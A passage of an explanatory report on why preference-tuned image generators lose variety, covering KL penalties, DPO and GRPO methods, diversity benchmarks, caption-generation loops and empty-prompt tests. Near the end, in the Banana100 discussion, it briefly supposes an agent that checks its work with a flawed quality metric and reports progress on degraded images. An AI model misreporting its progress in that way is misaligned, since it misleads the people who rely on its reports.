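|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | 0 | 60% | 44% | 7% | 0.03% |
| Garden scene | 0.5 | 30% | 36% | 27% | 2% |
| Studio bouquet | 1 | 10% | 20% | 66% | 98% |

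With a reward gap of 1, about 73% of people would choose the studio bouquet over the snapshot. Although that majority is fairly mild, the model makes studio bouquets 98% of the time at β = 0.1. It makes snapshots, which the other 27% would prefer, about three times in 10,000.

Tuning can also increase variety. At β = 1 the three styles are more evenly spread than in the base model, because the reward favours a style that used to be rare. The effective number of styles is the number of equally common styles that would be just as hard to predict. It rises from 2.5 in the base model to 2.9 at β = 1, then drops to 2.3 at β = 0.25 and 1.1 at β = 0.1.

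The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by ten does the same thing as dividing β by ten. Still, developers often use small values. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) uses 0.01 for generating images and 0.02 for editing them. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) calculate that with β at 0.001, a setting they describe as common, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one output more than 10⁴³ times as likely as another that started out equally likely. Real training stops well short of that ratio, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

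Their title seems to conflict with *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which gives a proof that the same penalty prevents mode collapse. Both papers start from the same formula. The proof correctly shows that every output the reference model could produce keeps some probability, but that probability can be tiny, such as three in 10,000. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) studies the case without a penalty, where maximising reward puts all the probability on the highest-scoring output.

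Under this formula, a tuned model's house style depends on both p_ref and r. Guo and colleagues therefore probably draw too sharp a line when they trace demographic bias mainly to pretraining data and aesthetic bias to preference tuning. GX-Chen and colleagues show how to calculate which term has the greater effect for any pair of outputs. In the flower example, studio bouquets become more likely than snapshots once β falls below about 0.56. Above that, snapshots remain more likely, as in the base model, even though the reward model scores bouquets higher.

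### The implicit reward

The formula also works in reverse. Someone who has both the tuned model and its reference model can recover the reward, up to a constant, from how much each picture's probability has changed:

implicit reward = β · log(p(x) / p_ref(x))

In the last column of the table, studio bouquets went from 10% to 98%, an implicit reward of 0.23. Snapshots went from 60% to 0.03%, an implicit reward of −0.77. The gap between them is 1, as in the original scores.

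So a tuned generator encodes a ranking of pictures in a precise sense, even though it cannot choose between two pictures shown to it. This ranking can differ from the model's default. At β = 1, for example, snapshots are still the most common style but have the lowest implicit reward.

But this is a preference only in a weak sense. The ranking exists only as a comparison between two models, not in the tuned model alone. Any further training that changes the probabilities, even on randomly chosen pictures, also produces an implicit reward. And because real tuning is imperfect, the recovered ranking may not match the reward model's.

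### How the main methods work

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains on the implicit reward itself and needs no separate reward model. It uses pairs of pictures in which one has already won, and reduces the loss

log(1 + e^(implicit reward of loser − implicit reward of winner))

This is the loss that reward models use, with the implicit reward in place of the score. Calculating the exact probability of a finished picture takes a lot of computation for a diffusion model, so Diffusion-DPO, which Bram Wallace and colleagues published in 2024, uses denoising errors instead. The software adds noise to both pictures, and the tuned and reference models each estimate the noise to remove. Training pushes the tuned model to improve on the reference model more for the winning picture than for the losing one.

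If the glossier picture wins every pair, this loss keeps falling as the gap between glossy and plain pictures widens, so only the length of training limits the gap. The choice of pairs also matters. In *Seeing Through Preferences*, Bansal, Srivastava and Karande (2026) cite a finding that a well-chosen 5% of a preference dataset can work better than the whole dataset, and warn that redundant pairs may bias training towards the most frequent patterns.

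Policy-gradient methods are a form of reinforcement learning. The early ones, DDPO and DPOK from 2023, treat each denoising step as a decision and the finished picture's score as the reward for the whole sequence of steps.

Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO brought a newer version of this to flow-matching models in 2025. Such a model normally follows a fixed path from its starting noise, which leaves no alternative steps to compare, so these methods add fresh randomness along the way. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, explain that Flow-GRPO does this without changing the overall mix of partly finished pictures at any step. The generator makes a group of pictures for one prompt, and the software gives each an advantage:

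advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training then makes pictures with positive advantages more likely, with a limit on how far each update can go and, optionally, the KL penalty.

He, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *GARDO* that dividing by the standard deviation can make training react strongly to differences that are just noise when a group's pictures are almost equally good. For example, rewards of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 give the same advantages as rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

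Without a penalty, training time takes over the role of β. Liu, Huang and colleagues model the process as competition between kinds of picture, in which each kind's share w grows at the rate

w · (its average reward − the overall average reward)

If the rewards stay constant, each share at time t is proportional to its starting share times exp(r·t). This is the tuning formula with t in place of 1/β, so the flower model would pass through the columns of the table from left to right, reaching 98% studio bouquets at t = 10. Stopping early has much the same effect as a stronger penalty.

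### Why variety can fall further than the formula predicts

If two styles have equal rewards, the exponential multiplies their probabilities by the same number, so a ratio of two to one stays two to one whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues present this as a limitation, since tuning never helps a rare style catch up with an equally rewarded common one. But it shouldn't make the rare style any rarer either. If only one of the two disappears, the cause must be something other than the ideal objective.

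The most obvious possible cause is error in the rewards. A reward model is unlikely to give two equally good styles exactly the same score, and at β = 0.1 a difference of 0.2 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring style by 7.4.

Raters may also like what is familiar, which researchers call typicality bias. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a systematic preference for typical text over novel alternatives, and *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) credits Zhang and colleagues with identifying it as a root cause of mode collapse in language models. To see how it works, suppose that raters' scores equal quality plus α·log p_ref(x), so that common outputs get a bonus. Ideal tuning then gives

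p(x) ∝ p_ref(x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(quality/β)

If all three flower styles are equally good and α equals β, their shares change from 60%, 30% and 10% to 78%, 20% and 2%. The most common style gains share even though nobody thinks it is better. The evidence for this bias comes from text, so its size for pictures is uncertain.

Training on a limited number of samples adds to the problem. A style with a 1% share will be missing from 79% of groups of 24 pictures, the group size that He and colleagues use. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, point out that both the reward and the penalty act only on pictures the model produces. Once a kind of picture stops appearing, the penalty cannot bring it back. The network may also be unable to represent some mixtures. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that if the network cannot represent the ideal mixture and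 β is small, training tends to settle on a narrow set of high-reward outputs.

The KL penalty is also weakest in the early denoising steps, which affect variety the most. Liu, Huang and colleagues had groups of pictures share their early steps and then diverge, and found that the first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in diversity. This fits the earlier evidence that layout and lighting settle early. The penalty for moving a partly finished picture by a given distance is inversely proportional to the variance of the random noise at that step, and this variance is largest at the start. The penalty therefore discourages small changes of texture near the end more than big changes of composition at the start.

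### Guidance and distillation

Guidance also reduces variety, and its mathematics is similar. If p(c|x) is the probability that picture x goes with caption c, then guidance of strength w approximately multiplies a picture's probability by

p(c|x)^w = exp(w · log p(c|x))

This has the same form as the tuning formula, with log p(c|x) as the reward and w in place of 1/β. The reward here measures how clearly the picture fits its caption, not how attractive it is. If a product uses both a tuned model and strong guidance, each reduces the variety of its images.

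Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, cites earlier work in which stronger guidance and some kinds of distillation improved single pictures but did worse when a user could pick from many attempts. This is consistent with the improvement coming from reduced variety. But the trade-off doesn't always appear. When Bhatnagar tested guidance scales from 1 to 7 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the highest gave the best results for choosing one picture out of 16. Distilled models may also produce a narrower range of pictures for reasons specific to distillation, which would help explain why accelerated models repeat particular colours.

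### How much variety do tuned models lose?

Liu, Li and colleagues tuned two versions of Stable Diffusion on PickScore and compared them with the originals on a fixed set of prompts. Their measures of diversity included DreamSim diversity, which uses a network trained to match people's judgements of how similar two pictures look, and the Vendi score. The Vendi score is similar to the effective number of styles, but it is calculated for whole pictures and counts a group of near-duplicates as little more than one picture.

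| Generator | Version | PickScore reward (0–1) | DreamSim diversity | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | Base model | 0.27 | 0.75 | 79.0 |
| SD 1.5 | Tuned, no penalty | 0.59 | 0.38 | 36.9 |
| SD 1.5 | Tuned with KL penalty | 0.55 | 0.42 | 43.7 |
| SD 1.5 | Tuned with DRIFT | 0.92 | 0.57 | 44.9 |
| SD 3.5 Medium | Base model | 0.17 | 0.65 | 72.7 |
| SD 3.5 Medium | Tuned, no penalty | 0.74 | 0.38 | 36.2 |
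| SD 3.5 Medium | Tuned with KL penalty | 0.74 | 0.40 | 39.1 |
| SD 3.5 Medium | Tuned with DRIFT | 0.91 | 0.47 | 44.0 |

Tuning without a penalty halved the Vendi score of both models, and the penalty recovered only a little of the loss. DRIFT, the team's method, recovered more, but both models still scored well below the originals. Tuning on HPSv2 gave similar results.

He and colleagues tuned the same Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a reward for passing GenEval, which checks objects, counts, colours and positions. Without a penalty, its GenEval score rose from 0.63 to 0.95 and its diversity fell from 21.8 to 15.6, on a scale based on distances between image features. Diversity can therefore collapse without a reward for beauty. GenEval should score a gloomy picture of three apples about the same as a sunny one, so under the ideal formula, tuning would hardly change their relative shares.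 The loss is therefore good evidence that reward errors or finite training also reduce diversity.

A penalty of β = 0.01, without the division by the standard deviation, kept diversity at 21.7 in this experiment. It is slightly puzzling that a penalty helped much more here than with PickScore. One possible reason is that PickScore gives certain looks higher scores, so the penalty has to counteract the reward, whereas with GenEval it mostly has to prevent drift. The two teams' penalties may also have differed in strength.

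These experiments test how varied a model's pictures are when the prompt leaves room for variation. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested prompts that explicitly ask for variety. They wrote 3,200 prompts that named particular kinds of face, art styles, layouts, or photographic tones such as black and white. They then tuned FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 with several methods.

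| Version | HPSv2.1 reward | Aesthetic predictor's score | Face similarity (lower is better) | Style coverage | Tonal variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.310 | 6.42 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 6.07 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 5.89 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.168 |
| D²-Align (the team's method) | 0.343 | 6.45 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.412 |

Tuning with Flow-GRPO removed three-quarters of the base model's style coverage. The team also reports that the tuned model produced nearly identical faces for prompts that described different people, and kept its usual look when prompts asked for black and white. The look is therefore a persistent default in this model.

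### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to strengthen the penalty or shorten training, but the model then improves less. In He and colleagues' experiment, the penalised model scored 0.81 on GenEval, while the unpenalised one scored 0.95 after the same number of steps. Liu, Huang and colleagues left the penalty out of their baseline because it slowed training so much.

Several teams instead reward variety directly, as Krea did for Krea 2. *DiverseGRPO* groups the pictures for each prompt by similarity and gives each picture a bonus of √(N/n), where N is the number of pictures for that prompt and n is the size of the picture's group. If 15 of 16 elephant pictures were front views and one was a side view, the side view would get a bonus of 4 and each front view about 1.03. The method also applies a stronger constraint to the early denoising steps and removes it from the later ones.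 At matched quality, its pictures were 14–19% more diverse than Flow-GRPO's, as measured by DreamSim. The comparison doesn't include the base model, so it doesn't show how much of the original variety remained.

DRIFT adds noise to the prompt's internal representation during training and rewards pictures for differing from the rest of their group. It also generates twice as many pictures as it trains on and drops the outliers, so training takes more compute. A botched picture also differs from its group, so Liu, Li and colleagues cap the reward for difference.

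*GARDO* applies the penalty only where the reward looks untrustworthy. It compares each picture's rank under the main reward with its rank under two other scorers, and penalises the roughly 10% with the most suspicious scores. It also gives good pictures more weight if they are unlike their neighbours, and periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the tuned one. On GenEval, it matched the unpenalised model's score of 0.95 and raised diversity to 25.0, above the base model's. The method depends on the other scorers having different faults from the main one.

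That success only partly carried over to tuning for taste. When Liu, Li and colleagues tested *GARDO* and *DiverseGRPO* on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore, each recovered only about a quarter of the DreamSim diversity that plain tuning had lost. Their own method, DRIFT, recovered about a third. The comparison may favor DRIFT because they developed it, but even DRIFT lost more than a quarter of the base model's diversity.

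D²-Align tries to correct the reward model instead. Chen and colleagues noticed that adding the word "realistic" to a prompt lowered HPSv2.1's score for an overly glossy picture, bringing the score closer to people's opinion. Their method learns a similar adjustment in an extra stage of about 2,000 training steps. It then tunes the generator on the corrected scores.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the target with a method called MARA. It sets a threshold for a good output and raises the rewards of good but rare outputs just enough to make all good outputs equally likely under the formula. This takes only a few extra lines of code. They tested MARA on language models and models that design molecules, so its value for pictures is unproven. Someone would also still have to decide which pictures count as good.

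Adding randomness during generation can also increase variety without changing the model. In tests by Liu, Li and colleagues, one such method, CADS, produced more diverse pictures than the base model but lowered the PickScore reward from 0.173 to 0.157.

### Are the gains mostly collapse?

Some critics say that the apparent progress from preference tuning is largely an illusion, because the model has only learned to repeat a few kinds of picture that people rate well. This is true in the flower example, where tuning at β = 0.1 raises the average reward from 0.25 to 0.99 without improving any individual style.

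For a real generator, one can split the gain in average reward into two parts:

gain = Σ (new share − old share) · old reward + Σ new share · (new reward − old reward)

The sums run over kinds of picture. The first part comes from making well-rated kinds more often, and the second from making each kind better. Even the first part is not always bad. If tuning removes pictures with six-fingered hands, few people will miss them, but a diversity score will still fall.

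Bhatnagar's experiment comes close to measuring how much tuning adds beyond selection. For each of 398 new prompts, it compared one picture from a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned on GenEval with the best of several pictures from the base model. On the roughly four-fifths of prompts that did not specify positions, a person who looked through up to three base pictures found a correct one about as often as a single tuned picture was correct. Selection could therefore have produced most of the gain from tuning on these prompts.

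Prompts that specified positions, such as one object left of another, gave a very different result. People found a correct picture among eight from the base model for only 52% of these prompts, while a single picture from the tuned model was correct for 92%. Across all the prompts, the tuned model solved 20 that the base model failed in 128 attempts, and the base model solved 3 that the tuned one failed. With 1,024 attempts, the base model solved half of those 20. Tuning had mostly turned rare successes into common ones, but for some prompts the successes were so rare that no user would have found them. Choosing from 16 pictures also takes about 16 times as much computing per prompt, so Bhatnagar estimates that 1,000 GPU-hours of tuning would save as much computing as it used after about 134,000 prompts.

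All this concerns correctness, which is easier to check than taste. Part of the measured gain in taste comes from reward over-optimisation, which means raising the reward model's score past the point where people agree that the pictures are better. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) divides the effects of over-optimisation into semantic collapse, where pictures lose recognisable content, and diversity collapse. Researchers commonly detect over-optimisation by scoring the pictures with reward models that were not used in the tuning.

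Chen and colleagues' results look like a clear case of reduced variety. Flow-GRPO raised the HPSv2.1 score of FLUX.1-dev by 18%, but the PickScore result barely moved, from 0.240 to 0.239, and ImageReward rose only from 1.670 to 1.703. The aesthetic predictor and GenEval scores both fell. The model had narrowed to pictures that score well on HPSv2.1 but mostly no better than before on the other measures. The critics are, if anything, too generous, because they assume that the surviving pictures are well rated.

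But models can also score higher without collapsing. D²-Align raised ImageReward to 1.771 and PickScore to 0.246 while also increasing style coverage, and it had the best win rate in the team's user study. With a light penalty, He and colleagues' GenEval-tuned model improved slightly on PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv3 with almost no loss of diversity. DRIFT reached higher rewards than plain tuning and kept more variety. If the gains came only from collapse, methods that preserve more variety should have gained less.

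The critics' claim therefore fits heavily tuned models with little or no penalty much better than preference tuning in general. Developers might miss the problem because reward models score one picture at a time, and voters on public leaderboards compare one picture from each of two models. A studio bouquet may deserve to win every such comparison, and the repetition becomes obvious only to someone who asks for twenty pictures of flowers.

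## What do models produce when they run without human direction?

Even a heavily tuned generator normally depends on people for its prompts. One way to look for a taste of its own is to remove human direction, either by feeding a model's output back in as the next input or by giving it no prompt at all. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. In a loop of two models, the images lost their connection to the starting prompts and drifted towards familiar scenes. This is much weaker evidence about the generator's taste than the press coverage suggested.

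### From a prime minister to a red sofa

In each round, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) made a picture from a prompt, and LLaVA, a model that describes images, wrote a caption of at most 50 words. That caption became the next prompt. Nothing else carried over between rounds, and neither model's weights changed.

The researchers wanted the starting prompts to be as different from one another as possible. A language model wrote one-sentence scenes from random words, and a search program spent 2,000 steps replacing the least distinctive scenes, which left 100 prompts. The team ran each prompt for 100 rounds at each of seven temperature settings, which control how randomly LLaVA chooses its words, for a total of 700 runs.

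In *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer*, Milton reports on one loop that began with a prompt about a prime minister studying strategy documents and trying to win public support for a fragile peace deal under the threat of military action. The first picture showed a man in a suit against newsprint, and the 34th showed a classical library. By the 100th, the pictures had converged on a luxurious sitting room with red sofas and drapes.

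The team measured the drift by turning each caption into an embedding and calculating the cosine distance between embeddings, which is 0 when they point the same way and grows as the meanings diverge. The last captions were about 0.85 to 0.87 from their starting prompts, almost as far as the starting prompts were from one another (about 0.90), so very little of the original was left. Higher temperatures made each step larger but barely changed the final distance from the starting prompt. Step sizes levelled off after about 20 rounds, although each caption still differed noticeably from the one before.

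The researchers sorted the 700 final captions into 12 groups: sports, formal interiors, lighthouses, city streets at night, Gothic cathedrals, pompous interiors, industrial and vintage scenes, rustic buildings, food and domestic scenes, palaces, villages, and landscapes or animals in dramatic light. They call the result "visual elevator music". They regard these motifs as attractors, kinds of picture that a repeated process moves towards from many starting points and then stays near. When they extended the loop to 1,000 rounds, the pictures became consistent after about 100 but sometimes switched to another motif several hundred rounds later. They did not study these long runs systematically.

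### Why chains drift

Psychologists have found similar drift in people. In Frederic Bartlett's experiments, published in 1932, one person reproduced a story or picture from memory, the next person reproduced that version, and so on. Details dropped out, and the stories came to fit what the participants already expected. In 2007 Michael Kalish, Thomas Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky had people learn a relationship between two quantities from the previous person's answers. Whatever relationship the first person saw, the chains tended to end with a rising straight line. Researchers call this process iterated learning.

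Griffiths and Kalish also explained mathematically why it happens. Each learner has a prior, p(h), which is how probable each hypothesis h seems before any evidence. The learner sees data d from the previous learner, adopts a hypothesis with probability p(h|d), and produces new data for the next. Suppose that the learners in one generation of many chains already hold each hypothesis as often as the prior says. The share of the next generation that holds h is then

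Σ p(d) · p(h|d) = p(h)

where the sum runs over all possible data. The shares stay the same from then on, and chains that start elsewhere approach them. In the long run, the chain reflects what its members found probable all along and contains no trace of where it began.

A small bias at each step is enough. Suppose that in every round a scene of another kind has a 10% chance of turning into a room, while a room has a 0.5% chance of turning into something else. The share of rooms, r, stops changing when as many scenes leave as arrive:

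0.005 · r = 0.1 · (1 − r), so r = 0.1 / 0.105 ≈ 95%

| Round | Share of rooms, starting with none | Share of rooms, starting with only rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 64% | 97% |
| 20 | 85% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 95% |

Only the ratio of the two probabilities affects the final share. With chances of 1% and 0.05%, rooms would still reach a 95% share, but about ten times as slowly. With chances this small, someone who looked at a single round would hardly notice the bias. At the original probabilities, a chain that reaches a room stays there for 200 rounds on average, which resembles the sudden switches in the 1,000-round runs.

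Researchers have found the same magnification in artificial learners. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes an experiment by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik with 300 generations of ten small neural networks each. The networks learned quantifiers, words like "most" and "some", starting with randomly generated ones. Individual networks learned a certain regular type of quantifier slightly more easily, and over the generations the invented languages came to favour that type.

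In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), language models trained on their own output for ten generations also moved towards a common pattern, and the measured difference between separate runs roughly halved. SDXL and LLaVA learned nothing during their loop, so the comparison with iterated learning is only an analogy. But the arithmetic in the room example requires only that each picture depend on the one before.

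The same arithmetic provides a baseline for the loop. Suppose a perfect captioner writes each caption as often as it accompanies such a picture in the training data, and a perfect generator draws each picture as often as it accompanies such a caption. Their loop would settle into the training set's mixture of pictures. The final pictures would keep no trace of the prime minister in the prompt, but they would be as varied as the training data. Losing the prompt therefore doesn't show a preference for bland pictures. Evidence of one would be final pictures that are less varied than the training images, or skewed toward different subjects or styles.

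Hintze and colleagues did not make that comparison. They also ran SDXL at the usual guidance scale of 7.5, which favours pictures that clearly match their captions over unusual ones, and each loop applied that bias 100 times.

### Are there really 12 endings?

The number 12 comes from k-means clustering, which divides any set of points, even 700 random captions, into as many groups as the researcher asks for. The team chose 12 using the elbow method, which adds groups until another one no longer makes them much tighter. Choosing that point takes judgment, so 12 isn't a count of naturally distinct kinds of scene.

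Hintze and colleagues found between 14 and 20 groups at single temperatures, but only 12 when they grouped all 700 endings together. The drop probably has more to do with how their method behaves on 100 points and on 700 than with the pictures themselves. They interpret it as a sign that every temperature leads to the same few places, but adding pictures to a collection can't remove a kind that was already there. If one temperature really produced 20 distinct kinds, the whole collection would have at least 20.

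Among the 100 final pictures at a temperature of 0.9, bridges, lonely trees and rooms with three tall windows recur often enough to notice without an algorithm. But the abstract overstates this by describing all the runs as converging to "nearly identical visuals", when some end with a football match and others with a cathedral. Measuring how much the final captions differ from one another would have been more informative than counting groups, but the main text gives this figure only for the starting prompts. Because the team selected those prompts for their variety, a sample of ordinary captions would be a fairer comparison.

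The press simplified the finding further. Gizmodo's headline, *AI Image Generators Default to the Same 12 Photo Styles, Study Finds*, and a similar one in PetaPixel are wrong in two ways. The 12 groups are mostly subjects, not styles. A lighthouse, for example, can appear in a watercolour or a blurred snapshot. The groups are also not defaults in the usual sense, because they appeared only after 100 rounds of captioning. In the room example, only 10% of other scenes become rooms in the first round, so the final 95% is a poor estimate of the default.

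Gizmodo also calls LLaVA an image generator and gives the number of runs as 1,000. It contrasts the loop with the human game of telephone, which it says ends in "extreme variance", but the experiments on iterated learning found that human chains converge too.

Ahmed Elgammal, a computer scientist who works on creative AI, gives a more careful reading in *‘Visual elevator music’* (2026). He treats the loop as a diagnostic tool that reveals what survives when nobody intervenes, and grants that captions lose detail whether a person or a machine writes them. He also points out that the narrowing happened without any retraining. But he concludes that cultural stagnation is "already happening", which an experiment with no artists, audiences or editors can't establish.

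### How much is the captioner's doing?

A 50-word caption omits most of what is in a picture, which itself omits much of the story it illustrates. No image can show that a peace deal is fragile, for example, so that part of the prompt would disappear almost immediately whatever the models' tastes. The team left the first image out of its analysis of the runs for a similar reason. Scenes that are easy to draw and easy to name, such as a lighthouse, have the best chance of surviving many rounds.

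When an image generator and a captioner run in a loop, the generator must fill in whatever each caption omits. *Learning How To Ask* (2024) describes a loop that began with the words "a happy day". The generator added details, the captioner wrote them down, and the next prompt included them. In this way, details that the generator added become instructions for the next image. In the same paper, loops that began with a picture instead of text stayed close to that picture, even when they were long.

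LLaVA's instructions may also have contributed to the polish. Hintze and colleagues told it to describe each image "in vivid, artistic terms", so the loop was not entirely free of human direction. Because this instruction applied in every round, the prompts were very likely to end up mentioning things like glowing windows and dramatic skies. Repeating the experiment with a request for plain, factual captions would show how much of the look comes from that phrase.

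The instructions didn't require a caption to distinguish its picture from others, either. An experiment on human language by Kirby, Cornish and Smith suggests that such a requirement can make a large difference. Each participant learned invented words for 27 meanings from the previous participant's answers. According to a new analysis in *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (2026), the number of distinct words fell from 27 to between two and five within ten generations. When the experimenters removed words with more than one meaning from what each person learned, about 16 remained. Requiring each caption to identify its picture among several might preserve more variety in the same way.

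Hintze and colleagues tested whether the generator or the captioner matters more by pairing each of four generators with each of four captioners and running every pair from 40 starting prompts. The choice of captioner explained 13.6% of the variance in how far the captions moved per round, while the choice of generator explained 0.2%, no more than chance would produce (p = .66). About 85% of the variance remained unexplained.

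One of the generators, Playground v2, is heavily tuned to make attractive pictures. Its captions moved about as far per round as those from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had aesthetic filtering but no comparable tuning. This is decent evidence that preference tuning does not cause the drift. However, two loops could move equally far per round and still end up with different kinds of pictures. The endings did vary slightly from one pair of models to another, so tuning could still affect where a loop ends up. The team also measured distances between captions rather than pictures, which gives the captioner's choice of words more influence on the result.

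Hintze and colleagues generated their SDXL images at 512 × 512 pixels. SDXL normally produces images at 1024 × 1024, the size *CUPID* (2024) used to get objects in enough detail. Generating images at an unusual size can change how a model frames a scene, although the repetition also appeared with the other generators.

Hintze suspects the training data. In Milton's report, he says the common denominator in the models' millions of training images is what people choose to photograph. This is plausible, but the team did not test it by varying the training data. The LAION predictor's high scores for city scenes are a suggestive parallel, though they have not been shown to be a cause. A motif can dominate because many chains arrive at it or because few leave it, as the room example shows. A subject's frequency in the training data would mainly explain why chains arrive at it, while its ease of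 captioning and redrawing would explain why so few leave. Counting arrivals and departures in the stored captions would help separate the two explanations.

### Loops with other models

No later experiment repeats the whole design with newer models, but several test parts of it. In *Saying the Unsaid*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran five-round loops with GPT-4o as captioner and DALL-E 3 as generator. Even when the prompt named a single subject, such as a cow, the subject had disappeared or turned into something else by the fifth round in 26.4% of cases. That is a loss of about 6% per round. If the loss continued at that rate and no subject reappeared, about two chains in 1,000 would still have their subject after 100 rounds. Drift is therefore not limited to small open models.

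Style seems even more fragile. When Zhao and colleagues asked for an object in the style of Van Gogh, the combination broke down in 77% of cases. They also compared systems from OpenAI, StepFun and Qwen on 400 pairs of objects, recording how long both objects stayed in the picture. The results correlated at about 0.5 between companies, so pairs that lasted in one company's system tended to last in the others. This could reflect similar training data, or some pairs may be harder for anyone to draw and describe.

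In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) used a newer pair, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and LLaVA-NeXT. They asked LLaVA-NeXT to describe only the person's activity or emotion. The loop settled within a few rounds, so their main experiments used only one round. When the loop started from photographs of happy faces, the share of women rose from 59% to 92% in that round. The people also became younger, and the share who looked Asian fell from 16% to under 1%.

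The captions rarely mentioned gender, age or ethnicity, so these shifts mostly reflect what the generator does when a prompt doesn't specify them. LLaVA-NeXT also labelled the generated people, so some of the change may be labelling error. Still, one round measures a default more directly than the end of a long chain, because the bias has not yet built up. Dogan and colleagues did not study light or composition, but the same method would work for both. A researcher could caption a thousand varied photographs without mentioning style, generate one picture from each caption, and compare the two sets.

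Models differ greatly in how fast they drift. In *The Telephone Game*, Mollah, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested seven systems, including a LLaVA and SDXL pair. BAGEL, a single model that both describes and generates images, kept the original meaning over many rounds, whereas VILA-U and Janus lost it quickly. In their examples, a baseball bat became a spoon, four clocks became a crowd of clocks, and a realistic picture turned into a cartoon. None of these changes is obviously a move towards bland, generic imagery. The study measured how far each chain moved from its own start, not whether different chains ended in the same place, so its results are better evidence of drift than of convergence.

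When the loop has no captions, the pictures degrade instead of turning into palaces. In *Banana100*, Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues (2026) asked Nano Banana Pro for an exact replica of a picture, then for a replica of that replica, and so on for 100 rounds. The pictures filled with noise and often took on a green tint, and the damage was obvious after five to ten copies. Three other models degraded in different ways over 20 copies. FLUX.2 scattered dots over objects, Qwen Image Edit simplified textures and duplicated objects, and Nano Banana 2 added wrinkles along outlines.

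Tang and colleagues also tried reducing each picture to patches of colour and outlines, then rebuilding a photograph from these. This removed the noise, but also almost all of the content. Captions may have a similar effect, because text can't record specks of noise and also leaves out what was particular about each picture. If so, every round starts with a clean picture, and the tidy finish of the pictures in Hintze and colleagues' experiment is partly due to the captions as well as to SDXL.

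An automatic judge might not have detected the damage. Of 23 common measures of image quality, 21 did not consistently rate the noisy copies as worse. On one of them, BRISQUE, a picture's score improved from 34.1 to −9.8 after 20 copies (lower is better), although the picture looked far worse. An agent that used such a score to check its own work could keep degraded pictures and report progress.

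### Nonsense prompts and empty prompts

Loops mix the generator's tendencies with the captioner's. A more direct approach is to give the generator alone a prompt with little or no meaning. Simonen and colleagues came close to this in their study of Midjourney's stock pictures. They wrote 130 prompts that it probably wouldn't recognise, such as misspelt words, invented names and Finnish nouns, and found ten recurring images, including a woman with a bird in place of a hat. In their larger collection of pictures from users' short prompts, about 5% fell into groups of similar recurring images, with motifs such as towns on floating islands and people climbing endless stairs.

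These dreamlike scenes have little in common with stock photographs of lighthouses, and they changed between versions of Midjourney, which counts against the idea that all generators default to the same kind of image. The researchers used the same starting noise for all 130 prompts. When they changed it, the same prompt gave a different default image with some of the same motifs. Adding "in the style of cubism" changed the look but kept the motif, so Midjourney's default subjects and default style seem to be partly separate. The researchers had also set Midjourney's stylize control to 0, which would have weakened the default style.

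An empty prompt goes one step further. In practice, as the student report *CS 7150 Final Project* explains, the software passes an empty piece of text through the same text encoder as any other prompt. Classifier-free guidance already uses this empty-prompt prediction at every step. When the user's prompt is itself empty, the two predictions are identical and the guidance formula reduces to

ε̃ = (1 + w)·ε(z) − w·ε(z) = ε(z)

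The guidance strength, w, cancels out. An empty prompt therefore removes the captioner, the user's words and the exaggeration that guidance adds, and leaves mainly the network's weights. (This does not apply to distilled models with guidance built in, or to products that expand the prompt first.)

If a base model produced many sunsets without a prompt, that might show only that its training set was full of them. A tuned model's pictures may reflect damage from fine-tuning rather than taste. *Unconditional Priors Matter! Improving Conditional Generation of Fine-Tuned Diffusion Models* (2025) found that fine-tuning on narrow data made pictures generated without a prompt noticeably worse. Pictures generated with a prompt also suffered, because guidance relies on predictions made both with and without the prompt. Taking the empty-prompt prediction from another pretrained model improved them.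 The research covered models fine-tuned for new kinds of input, so preference tuning may do less harm, or a different kind.

The most useful comparison would be to run a base model and its tuned version with an empty prompt and the same several thousand samples of starting noise. People would first need to check the images for damage, since automatic quality scores can miss it. If both versions produced soft light and tidy compositions equally often, the look would probably come from pretraining. If only the tuned version did, tuning would have changed what the model produces even without a prompt.

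## Can a model's default style be changed?

Developers can test where a look comes from by changing one part of a system and seeing whether the look changes. If two generators share an architecture but are tuned differently, and their default pictures differ, the architecture doesn't determine the look. These tests are limited because later training can hide a tendency that an earlier stage caused.

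The most detailed accounts of trying to change a model's default style come from Krea, which tried to get rid of the "AI look" in 2025 and 2026. Krea was describing its own products, and its accounts mostly lack ablation figures, which would show the effect of changing one part of training while keeping the rest the same. The accounts are good evidence of what Krea did and what its staff noticed, but weaker evidence of which changes caused the results.

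### How Krea gave Flux a different look

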